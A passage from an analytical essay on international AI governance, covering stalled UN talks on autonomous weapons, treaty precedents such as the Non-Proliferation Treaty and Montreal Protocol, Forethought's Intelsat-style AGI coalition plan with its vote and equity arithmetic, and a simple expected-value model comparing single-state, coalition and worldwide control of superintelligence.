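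Løvold (2026), writing for a publication of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text was weakened over a week of talks. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening every operative part was in dispute. On Friday night, supporters agreed to replace "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed by 3:30 on Saturday morning. The countries agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which leaves Russia and the United States with a veto over anything binding.

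Both countries want fewer limits on developing these weapons. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that some negotiators called the result better than nothing because it showed that the process could still function. Vetoes were only part of the problem, since Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI two days earlier was also vague, even though only two governments had negotiated it.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside forums that require consensus, as they did for landmines in 1997. More than 160 countries joined the landmine ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did. A similar treaty on advanced AI would restrain almost nobody close to building it.

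### Two treaties that worked

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which Ryan uses as a precedent for AI, succeeded because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They wrote matching drafts and took them to a wider group, which changed them. The treaty took effect once the two superpowers, Britain and 40 other countries had ratified it, so it didn't have to wait for France and China, which joined only in 1992.

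Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member board can report a violator by vote, and it reported Iran in 2006 by 27 votes to 3. The inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991, and governments then gave them stronger powers in countries that agreed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 could have them by the 1970s.

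The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, did better still. Every UN member has joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally covered. Its design avoided both of Underdal's conditions:

- It took effect when 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so reluctant countries couldn't hold it up.
- Members can tighten limits on chemicals already covered by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries. The new limits bind everyone without another ratification. Members have reached consensus in practice, but a lone objector knows that a vote could follow.
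- A fund, created in 1990, pays developing countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after holding out for such help.
- Members may not trade the chemicals with countries outside, which made staying out expensive.

The original deal would only have halved the use of the main chemicals by the end of the century, but within five years members had agreed to end their use in rich countries by 1996. A weak agreement can therefore be a good start if members can strengthen it without needing everyone to agree again.

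Circumstances also helped. A few companies made most of the chemicals and expected to sell the substitutes. The American government's analysis found that the benefits would far exceed the costs. AI is similarly concentrated. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The two countries could therefore agree on limits covering about 90% of that computing power. But no substitute would give them the same military and economic advantage as frontier AI. Both treaties show that good design can bring in the reluctant majority of countries once the leading countries want a rule, but not that it can persuade the leading countries themselves.

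### What the UN's AI bodies have produced

The General Assembly can act without American consent, but only when its decisions are not binding. In February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of its AI panel, with Paraguay and the United States against, according to the United Nations. The United States had asked for the vote because it objected to the panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Under the consensus rule of the weapons talks, that objection alone would have blocked the appointments.

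The UN scientific panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July, warns that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). It also finds that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel's leaders chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This probably makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but leaves them to decide how to respond.

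Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva a few days later, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement from the chairs' summary, none of which commits a government to do anything. They are that AI has great promise if governments weigh the risks, that countries have very unequal access to it, that human rights and children need protection, and that nobody can govern AI alone.

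Governments differed even in how they treated human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) notes that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay based their statements on human rights law, while neither Japan nor the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, mentioned human rights. Access to AI was the only theme that recurred everywhere and might lead to commitments. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations beforehand, governments were the only kind of participant to put building countries' capacity first, while most others put safety first. A body that includes every government may therefore be better at spreading benefits than at limiting dangerous systems.

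The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the new chairs must also get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities before a review that September. That will be harder, because the first chairs could write their summary without every government's approval.

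Smaller groups have moved faster. Huxiu's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026), a digest of an article from Australia's Lowy Institute, contrasts the non-binding statements of global summits with the European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive binding law on AI. The article attributes the smaller groups' speed to their size and similar views. The voting rule also helps because the EU can pass such laws with the support of 55% of member states containing 65% of its people. But the EU has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, which suggests that even a like-minded group with binding powers may hesitate to use them.

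### What happens while nobody agrees

Deadlock can be useful when a decision would be hard to reverse. Suppose nine countries jointly control a superintelligence and vote on permanent changes to its values. Each accepts a good proposal with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.7. As in the table above, unanimity lets through 63% of good proposals and 4% of bad ones. A two-thirds rule lets through almost all good proposals, but also 73% of bad ones. If one proposal in ten is bad, unanimity is better whenever a bad change does more than about five times as much harm as a good one does good. A permanent mistake could easily be that much worse, especially since members can propose a rejected good change again later.

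With 193 members, a nine-tenths rule would do better than either. More than 99% of good proposals would get the necessary 174 votes, and practically no bad ones would. This result depends on governments judging independently, and any bloc of 20 could still block every proposal. But it shows that a large membership can help avoid mistakes if no single member has a veto.

All of this assumes that nothing irreversible happens while members disagree. A failed vote leaves the AI's values unchanged if members jointly control the only superintelligence, but if they are negotiating limits on separate national projects, it lets those projects continue. Buchanan and Tullock thought the most harmful rule was one that let any single member act for the whole group, such as a town where any resident could order road repairs at everyone's expense. Requiring unanimity to limit AI has much the same effect,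 because any country that objects can go on building systems whose risks fall on everyone. *The Rule of Unanimity* therefore treats a failure to act together as a cost, even though nobody has voted for anything harmful.

The harm from delay grows quickly with AI. Diplomats gave themselves two more years to discuss autonomous weapons. At the rate the UN panel reports, the software tasks that AI agents can handle would become 11 to 64 times larger in that time. Delay also helps whichever country is ahead, because it comes to need the others less and they lose bargaining power.

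Governments could agree now that the largest training runs need their joint approval, and that developers must stop if governments can't reach a decision. Deadlock would then hold back AI development instead of letting it continue. The Non-Proliferation Treaty works a little like this. Its conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed text, but its ban on new nuclear powers stayed in force.

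The United States and China would both have to accept such a rule first. Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning suggests that people accept protective rules most readily before they know who will gain from them. The United States already has most of the computing power and the best models, so it has more reason to refuse than it did a few years ago.

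## Designing a coalition that shares benefits and admits new members

A few democracies could start an AI project without waiting for 193 governments to agree, and commit to sharing the profits and admitting others later. Forethought has drafted the most detailed such plan. Under it, outsiders would get money but almost no votes, and the United States might control even the major decisions alone. The plan also includes a promise to renegotiate, but the countries best able to enforce that promise would gain little by doing so.

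### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill named the plan after Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), limiting other countries' influence to a few major decisions makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic.

Of the nine proposed founders, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out makes China more likely to join, but both could buy shares later. Forethought admits that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control over AGI.

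| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Apparently none |
| For sale in stages to new members | 23% | Only if a country buys them |

Founders pay for their equity, while countries in good standing get theirs free. To qualify, a country must not train very large models without permission or attack members. It also gets a promise of a "fair share of newly-valuable resources", which the draft treaty doesn't define. Only members may buy the most advanced chips.

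The draft admits countries and the largest companies by default if they invest and accept the rules, and rejecting a willing applicant counts as a major decision. But new members together could never buy half as much equity as the United States holds.

### Counting the votes

Other major decisions include limits on the AI's constitution, the release of models, amendments to the treaty and whether a country is in good standing. In the plan's summary, these decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes.

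How much that restrains the United States depends on which shares count towards the total:

| Shares that count | US share | All nine founders | What the US needs to reach two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 52% | 67% | All eight other founders |
| Founders' equity only | 78% | 100% | Nobody |
| Founders' equity plus the full 23%, if countries buy it all | 58% | 74% | Holders of another 8 points |

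If all equity counts, the nine founders together exceed the two-thirds threshold by a third of a percentage point. If the eight partners hold equal shares of about 1.9% each, every founder would have something close to a veto, because a proposal that lost any one founder's support would fail unless other countries had bought shares and supported it.

If only voting shares count, which seems the more natural reading, the project starts in the second row. The United States has 52/67 of the votes and can decide everything alone, including the first version of the AI's constitution. It keeps its two-thirds majority until other countries have bought x points of equity, where

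52 / (67 + x) = 2/3,

so x is 11. Shares that companies buy carry no votes. If American companies bought 12 of the 23 points for sale, other countries could never buy enough to end the American majority. Writing the six-founder rule into the treaty would fix this, and its absence may be an oversight.

### What an American and an Indian would get

Suppose that India stays outside in good standing, as do all the other 183 UN members that aren't founders. These 184 countries have about 7.4 billion people. The plan divides half of the reserved 10% equally between countries and half by population, so India's share is

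5%/184 + 5% × 1.45/7.4 ≈ 1.0%.

The United States has a 52% share for 347 million people and India has 1.0% for 1.45 billion, so an American's share is about 217 times as large as an Indian's. If the project made $100 trillion a year in profit, which is somewhat less than the world's present output, each American would get about $150,000 and each Indian about $690. Americans would have paid for their shares, but the cost would be small compared with those profits.

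Even if India bought every share for sale, an American would still have nine times as much equity as an Indian. The equal division between countries greatly favors the smallest ones. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get 18 times as much equity per person as the United States. Dividing the whole 10% by population would nearly double India's share without reducing the founders' share.

The founders' shares are uneven too. The United States produces about 60% of the founders' combined output but gets 78% of their equity. Forethought reasons that the likely alternative to the project is American domination, so the United States would have to do well out of any deal.

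### Kill switches and split keys

The United States might seize the data centres once they contained an AGI. To deter this, MacAskill would put half of them in other founding countries and give the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches.

If any one leader could shut everything down, accidents would be a serious problem. Suppose each switch has a 2% chance a year of going off through error, malice or hacking. The chance that at least one of the nine goes off in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁹, or 17%. If a shutdown needed three switches, the chance of this happening would be below 0.1%. But any three of the United States' eight partners could still shut the project down against its wishes, and it might well refuse such terms. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

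Under the plan, the project also encrypts the model weights and uses a method called secret sharing to give each founder a part of the key, so that six must cooperate to decrypt the weights. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. The project draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each country one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two countries can work out the line from their points and find the 7, but one country alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through its point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six countries out of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

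This protects weights in storage, but the project has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the building might then copy them. Some chips can hide the decrypted weights from the building's owner, though American companies design most of these chips.

The split may be more useful for giving the partners the independent forces that Montesquieu thought the free members of a confederation needed. Six of the eight partners could decrypt the model without American help and run it on their half of the computing power.

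### What happened to the real Intelsat

The United States dominated Intelsat at first but accepted a much smaller role within ten years. It had 61.0% of the votes under the interim terms of 1964, according to the annex to UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Forethought's figure of 60.1% is probably an error, since the countries' quotas add up to 100% only if the US quota is 61.0%.

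On fourteen important matters, including budgets and the type of satellite, the United States also needed partners with at least 12.5% of the votes. Britain and France together had 14.5%. For some urgent matters still undecided after 60 days, the threshold fell to 8.5%, exactly the share that Canada, Australia and Japan held together. Europe could therefore delay these urgent decisions but not block them. A rule like this would suit an AI project, because the United States could never satisfy it alone, however large its share.

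New members could hold at most 17% between them, so the American share could not fall below 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6%. In return, the United States had to convene a conference in 1969 to renegotiate the terms, and the parties were to aim for a permanent arrangement by 1 January 1970. That arrangement had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union and give all parties a chance to help set policy. MacAskill's draft sets a deadline of five years after AGI, or 2045 if that is sooner. It does not require a conference, guarantee anything about the new terms or specify who may take part.

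There were 69 members when the talks began, and the talks took 27 months. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for the last part, told Seavey (1985), in *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, that the members wanted an international organisation instead of one the United States dominated. Comsat, the private American company that managed the satellites, accepted change because it saw more and more countries joining.

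The permanent terms took effect in February 1973, three years late. Under the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), each member's share depended on how much it used the satellites, and no board member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Every state had one vote in an assembly. The board could also approve a decision if all but three of its members agreed, whatever their shares, so the United States lost its veto. According to GAO, the audit agency of Congress, the American share was 19% by 1996, still the largest.

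The United States could legally have refused all this. According to the UK Treaty Series, the interim terms stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them. The permanent terms needed approval from members holding two thirds of the quotas, which was impossible without American consent.

The United States agreed for reasons that may not apply to AI. Forethought explains that it wanted goodwill during the Cold War and needed other countries to build or allow ground stations. All sides expected its technological lead to shrink. It had also already made the early decisions, which it cared about most, especially the type of satellite. A country whose lead in AI was growing would have much less reason to give up control, and early decisions about AI could be permanent.

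Intelsat's permanent terms did little to restrain rival systems. The United States had wanted a single global system, while Europe wanted to be able to build its own. They agreed that Intelsat would judge whether a proposed system would harm it economically, but members were free to ignore the finding. In 1985, just after American regulators had approved private rivals, Washburn told Seavey that the United States could go ahead even if Intelsat, which then had 110 members, found that they would cause serious harm. The result for satellites was more competition, but in an AI coalition, a founder that was free to train its own superintelligence could escape every other rule.

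### Selling shares to everyone

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which private companies develop AGI and anyone in the world, including foreign governments, may invest. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and isn't strongly committed to it.

Governments would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. Some shares could carry extra votes, perhaps only for citizens of countries that accept a common safety framework. The model needs no new treaty, so it could start quickly. It would also give rich and influential Americans a financial reason to oppose a seizure, much as lenders to the English government had allies in Parliament after 1688.

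The weakness of open investment is that poor people own almost no shares. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The paper puts it at perhaps 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. MacAskill's plan scores about 0.8 before it sells any shares to new members, assuming that governments divide their equity equally among their citizens. The plan would probably spread the money more evenly than open investment, though governments may not pass the money on to their citizens.

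Foreign shareholders would also remain exposed to the host government's decisions. An order like the one that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026 could leave these shareholders with dividends but no access to the technology.

### Sharing a windfall

Another approach leaves ownership unchanged and shares only extreme profits. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits that are large compared with the world economy. In their example, a company gives away nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the portion between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

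A company whose profits reached 20% of world output would owe

0.009% + 1.8% + 5% ≈ 6.8%

of world output. At today's output of roughly $115 trillion, that would come to about $950 a year for every person alive. Companies should find the promise easy to make now, because most of them expect never to owe anything.

The promise covers only profits, so it would pay nothing if a government took over the company or if competition passed the gains to customers in rich countries. The company might also change the terms before they mattered. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond the caps going to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it removed the caps and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the company instead. The nonprofit may do well from this, but people who had hoped to benefit from the original terms had no vote on the change.

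### Gift or right

A legal formula for payments doesn't necessarily create a right to them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, under a formula in state law. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could at least vote the governor out, but under MacAskill's plan, outsiders could lose their equity income if the members judged them to be no longer in good standing, and outsiders would have no vote on that decision.

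Outsiders would be safer if they owned their shares outright and an independent court had to approve any suspension. But a country could then keep collecting income while it secretly trained a dangerous model. Withholding its payments during an investigation, and releasing them if it was innocent, would reduce this problem.

### Rules for admitting newcomers

Any member of the European Union can block a new country from joining. Applicants have to meet published standards on democracy, markets and law, and the prospect of joining helped to encourage reform in much of eastern Europe. Ten countries joined in 2004. But meeting the standards doesn't guarantee admission. North Macedonia became a candidate in 2005 and changed its name in 2019 to satisfy Greece. Bulgaria then blocked it over disputes about history and language, and it still hasn't joined. The EU also loses much of its influence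 over a country once it has joined, as Hungary's democratic decline under Orbán showed.

American history offers two other models. Under the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, part of the Northwest Territory could become a state, on equal terms with the original ones, once it had 60,000 free inhabitants. Five states eventually joined from that region. The treaty of 1848, under which Mexico gave up New Mexico, made a vaguer promise of admission at a "proper time" for Congress to judge. New Mexico had more than 60,000 people by 1850 but didn't become a state until 1912, partly because many politicians didn't want a state with a Spanish-speaking Catholic majority.

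An AI coalition should therefore admit countries automatically when they meet measurable conditions, such as allowing inspections and not using AI for repression. Members will still argue about whether a country meets them, so someone other than the members should decide. A country that later broke the conditions could lose its vote while its citizens kept their income, so they wouldn't be punished for what their government did.

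### Votes by person, state or contribution

The basis for voting changes each country's power enormously. These are the shares that four countries would have in a worldwide body:

| Basis | United States | China | India | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 4% | 17% | 18% | 0.0001% |
| One vote per state | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Economic output | 26% | 17% | 4% | Almost 0 |

Voting by population treats people equally, but it gives the Chinese government the votes of 1.4 billion people who can't remove it. With one vote per state, governments representing about 4% of humanity could form a majority. Voting by output or investment makes the richest countries willing to join, but it gives outsiders the fewest votes when they most need protection.

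In 1946, the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed a compromise in which each country's vote is weighted by the square root of its population. If voters decide independently, the chance that one person's vote settles a national election falls with the square root of the number of voters. India has 4.2 times as many people as the United States, so an Indian would have about half an American's chance of settling an election. Giving India about twice America's weight, instead of 4.2 times, would make up for this. The argument fails in countries without free elections. Where compatriots tend to agree, weights should be closer to proportional to population.

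Voting weights that change can also be dangerous. Intelsat's shifted power away from the United States because other countries' use of satellites grew. But if votes in an AI coalition followed economic output, and the American economy grew a hundredfold while the rest of the world's doubled, the American share would rise from 26% to about 95%. Fixed weights would prevent that, but they can preserve an unfair starting point. In the International Monetary Fund, the largest changes need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them with its share of about 16.5%. Governments agreed in 2010 to give emerging economies more weight, but the change took effect only in 2016, after Congress approved it.

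### Who could enforce a promise to renegotiate

A court could rule that the coalition had broken its promise but would need someone else to enforce the ruling. Outsiders would have little leverage over a coalition that controlled the whole chip supply chain, and the plan would weaken them further by denying them frontier chips.

The eight junior founders would be in the best position to enforce the promise, because they would hold kill switches, data centres and parts of the key. They might use these to get a better deal from the United States, but they would have much less reason to use them for India or Nigeria, because admitting billions of people on equal terms would also dilute their own shares. For the promise to be useful to outsiders, some outsiders would need to hold switches or parts of the key themselves, which would make leaks more likely.

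The founders could start the talks when AI begins to do most AI research, while they still need each other and outsiders may still have some leverage. If they wait until five years after AGI, an intelligence explosion could be long over.

The outcome if talks fail is just as important. Under Intelsat's rule, the old terms continue, so the country they favour can wait. An expiry date would put pressure on every member, but members can remove it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so the countries without nuclear weapons lost their best chance to demand faster disarmament. And few people would believe a threat as drastic as shutting down AI systems that hospitals and power grids depended on.

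A gradual transfer would be more believable. If the founders gave up 5% of their remaining equity each year, the American share would fall from 52% to 40% in five years without further agreement. If the treaty included the six-founder rule, the United States would then need others' support to stop the transfer. It could still ignore the schedule if it had full control of the AI.

Outsiders may have to choose between a larger share now and a promise of an even larger one later. Suppose India could either double its 1.0% share immediately or accept a promise that it would later get 17.7%, its share of the world's population. If India cared only about its expected share, the promise would be the better choice if it had at least a 6% chance of being kept. If India valued each doubling of its share equally, the chance would have to be about 24%. If the odds are worse than that, India should ask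 for the extra equity before the project starts.

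## Putting the estimates together

India's choice between more equity now and a promise of votes later depended on the value of each multiplied by the chance of getting it. The same method works for comparing the three options. With plausible numbers, a coalition beats a single state, and including everyone beats both unless it greatly reduces safety. Nobody can measure the inputs well, so knowing which changes would reverse the ranking is more useful than knowing the scores.

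### Three terms

The score for each option is

S × A × K.

- S is the chance of getting through the arrival of superintelligence without an AI takeover or a catastrophic war. It depends mostly on how long the leader can afford to pause and how much its rivals fear losing.
- A is the chance, given a safe arrival, that those in control still answer to people who can stop or remove them. The evidence for this comes from how often democracies lapse and whether partners can restrain the strongest member.
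- K is the share of value kept, given the first two, compared with including everyone. It depends on how value grows with the number of people included, how far values differ between countries, and how well the controllers treat outsiders.

The score is therefore an expected share of the value that full inclusion would bring if all went well. If outsiders have a right to a say, and no benefit can outweigh that right, multiplying the estimates won't capture it.

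### A worked illustration

These inputs are illustrative guesses:

| | S | A | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single state | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| Coalition | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| Everyone | p | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.92p |

Some of these estimates are better supported than others. The 0.7 for a single state's accountability matches the 30% risk that an average democracy breaks down within 24 years, and the coalition's 0.9 matches the 10% risk that most of nine democracies lapse, if each lapses independently. The coalition's 0.8 for value kept is slightly below the values from the logarithm and the square root. The single state's 0.7 for value kept is harder to defend, because the logarithm gives the United States 0.86.

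A worldwide project is a better choice than the coalition when 0.92p is more than 0.432, so p, its chance of arriving safely, must be above 0.47. It could therefore be up to 13 percentage points less likely than the coalition to arrive safely and still be the better choice. It is a better choice than the single state if p is above 0.32.

MacAskill uses a two-term version of this formula in *Better Futures*, multiplying the chance that humanity survives by how good the future is if it does. With an 80% chance of survival and a future 10% as good as it could be, removing every threat to survival would gain 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future ideal would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. When terms are multiplied, raising the lowest one to 1 increases the product the most. For the coalition in the table, raising safety (S), its lowest term, to 1 would add 0.29 to its score,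 while perfect accountability would add 0.05.

### Changing one input at a time

The last column below shows how likely a safe arrival must be for including everyone to beat the better of the other two options:

| Change | Single state | Coalition | Everyone needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Single state's S rises to 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Coalition's S falls to 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
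| Coalition's A falls to 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Coalition's K falls to 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Single state's K rises to 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Everyone's A falls to 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The coalition loses to the single state if its chance of safe arrival is below 0.41, its accountability below 0.61 or its share of value kept below 0.54. The moderate shared shock considered earlier cuts accountability only to 0.75, so the coalition would still win. It would also beat a perfectly accountable single state, which would score 0.42. But that result depends on the doubtful assumption that the single state keeps 0.7 of the value and the coalition 0.8. If both kept 0.8, a perfectly accountable single state would win with 0.48.

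Some people who worry about extinction want very few actors in charge, perhaps only one, until the dangerous period is over. MacAskill told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that this is "not an insane view", though he rejects it. In the illustration, a single state would need a 0.88 chance of safe arrival to match the score of the coalition, whose chance is 0.6.

K for both smaller options depends on how value is assumed to increase with the number of people included. If value grows with the logarithm of that number, K is 0.36 for the United States and 0.49 for the coalition, and including everyone is worth it only if the chance of safe arrival is at least 53%. If value is proportional to the number, K falls to about 0.04 for the United States and 0.09 for the coalition, and a 5% chance of safe arrival would be enough.

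### If a lapse isn't a total loss

So far, a future under an unaccountable ruler has counted as worthless. A benevolent dictator might preserve a good deal, though. If such a future is worth r, on the same scale as K, the score becomes

S × (A × K + (1 − A) × r).

With r at 0.5, the single state scores 0.38, the coalition 0.46 and everyone 0.96p. The coalition still scores higher than the single state, and everyone scores higher than the coalition if p exceeds 0.48, instead of 0.47. If safety is equal, the single state does not score higher than the coalition at any value of r up to 1.

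A milder view of dictatorship makes safety relatively more important. If a lapse is worth nothing, the coalition's chance of safe arrival can fall from 0.6 to 0.41 before the coalition does worse than the single state. If a lapse is worth 0.5, that chance can fall only to 0.50. Someone who thinks a dictator would probably be tolerable should therefore worry more about a coalition's bureaucracy and leaks. If dictators might fill the future with suffering, r, the value of a lapse, could be negative. At −1, the single state's expected value drops to 0.11 and the coalition's to 0.37.

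### Terms that move together

Multiplying the estimates works only if A is the chance of accountability in cases where arrival was safe. The chance of accountability across all cases could be higher or lower.

Suppose a slow and a fast intelligence explosion are equally likely. In a slow one, a single state has a 0.9 chance of arriving safely and a 0.9 chance of staying accountable. In a fast one, the chances are 0.3 and 0.5. The averages are 0.6 and 0.7, as in the illustration, but the state both arrives safely and stays accountable 48% of the time instead of 42%. The chance of accountability given safe arrival is then 0.8, and the state's score rises from 0.29 to 0.34.

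The link could also be negative. Secrecy and tight central control might protect the model weights and make it easier to pause, but they would also help a leader seize power. If tight control gives chances of 0.9 and 0.5, and loose control gives 0.3 and 0.9, both go well only 36% of the time and the score falls to 0.25.

MacAskill points out a similar problem with survival and value. A world that needed rescuing from catastrophe is more likely to be badly coordinated or badly led, so its future will probably be worse than average. Measures that make a safe arrival more likely may therefore add less to the score than the formula suggests.

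### A coalition in name only

On one reading of Forethought's draft treaty, the United States begins with enough votes to decide everything for the nine-country coalition. The coalition's accountability would then be the single state's 0.7, which cuts its score to 0.34. If the other members' citizens also have no influence, K falls to 0.7 and the score is 0.29, the same as for the United States alone. Any delay from running a nine-country project would then make the coalition worse than single-state control.

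Members that aren't democracies cause a different problem. Suppose nine members have equal votes and decide by majority, and each democracy has an independent 30% chance of lapsing:

| Autocracies at the start | Chance of an autocratic majority | Coalition's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.43 |
| 1 | 19% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 58% | 0.20 |

With two autocratic members, the coalition loses almost all of its advantage over a single democracy, and with three it ranks below the single democracy. Requiring six of the nine members to agree would help, but the figures are still a reason to be wary of admitting Gulf monarchies for their money and electricity.

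A single democracy can also be democratic in name only. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman didn't know until Roosevelt died. A secret AI project could leave American voters with little more control than foreigners have.

### What published rankings say

No published ranking scores the three options this way. The closest is Forethought's note on an international AGI project, which tentatively calls a project led by democracies the "most desirable feasible proposal", ahead of an American government project, regulated private companies and a project run by the United Nations. Forethought expects most of the gains to come from the project's monopoly on developing AGI, which would allow time for safety, and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. These correspond to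 S and A, so the ranking depends little on how much value is lost by leaving people out.

MacAskill, who wrote the note, says he isn't confident in the ranking. His main doubts are about how unusual such a regime would be, whether bureaucracy would lead to worse decisions, and whether the regime would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development. He told Wiblin that there was "a huge tension" between proposing this project and worrying about power grabs. He defended the proposal by arguing that a world that creates a coalition project would probably otherwise have had a purely American one. That is a good argument for the coalition over a single state, but it doesn't settle whether several competing companies would be better than either. In its companion note on world government, Forethought says it is only describing what becomes more desirable if the first AGI project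 might end up governing the world, and that other considerations could outweigh this.

Bostrom's ranking of the options depends on the criterion. An American national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership and influence, even if it stayed fully democratic. A United Nations project could include more people than his own proposal, open investment, but he doubts that it could move fast enough or that today's powerful governments and investors would support it. He therefore tentatively finds open investment relatively attractive among the realistic options. He developed the open investment model partly so that people could compare it with others.

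The forecasting group AI Futures Project ranks plans by how the United States deals with China. Its *AI 2040* (2026) recommends Plan A, a verified deal between the two countries that delays superintelligence until 2040. Developers would publish their research, and companies in several countries could catch up. The group prefers this plan to an unrestrained race, a race with modest safety rules, and a race in which the United States also sabotages Chinese projects. It also considers a complete shutdown, which it expects to be less stable.

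Plan A includes China in decisions about safety without creating a world government or giving Kenya a vote. It is still the best source of numbers for S when the main rival is included. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15% in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). But *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* reports that the team also sees about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade before 2040. If the 15% already allows for collapsed deals, S is about 0.85. If it covers only deals that hold, S is about 0.43 plus the probability that the deal collapses but the outcome is still safe. S would then pass the 0.47 break-even point if more than about one in eleven collapsed deals ended safely.

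Kokotajlo's team has also run about 100 role-playing exercises. In roughly ten of them, the United States and China had agreed in principle to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In one game, the AI did what people wanted, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Players invent much of what happens, so the games can't measure how often this would occur. The example still shows why a high S doesn't guarantee a high A, even when both rivals are included.

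### Ideal and realistic versions

People can easily make the mistake of comparing one option as its supporters imagine it with another as it would probably turn out. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) that Plan A gives America and China each other's best features, with America acquiring China's ability to direct industry and China acquiring American openness to audits. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and criticisms*, Bostrom tries to avoid this kind of mistake by comparing his model only with proposals that politicians might seriously consider, or with doing nothing.

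The illustration favours full inclusion in the same way. A worldwide body would include many unaccountable governments. If votes followed population, China's government alone would have 17% of them, so 0.92 for accountability seems too high. The 1.0 for value kept is also right only if institutions carry everyone's values into decisions, and a council of national leaders would lose most of that variety. With 0.8 for accountability and 0.9 for value kept, full inclusion would need a 0.60 chance of safe arrival, the same as the coalition's, which would remove the 13-point allowance for extra risk.

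### Whether an option can be reached

The scores assume that the world has already adopted the option. Somebody deciding what to campaign for also needs the chance of success and the result of failure. If success has probability q, the campaign is worth

q × (score of the option) + (1 − q) × (score of the fallback).

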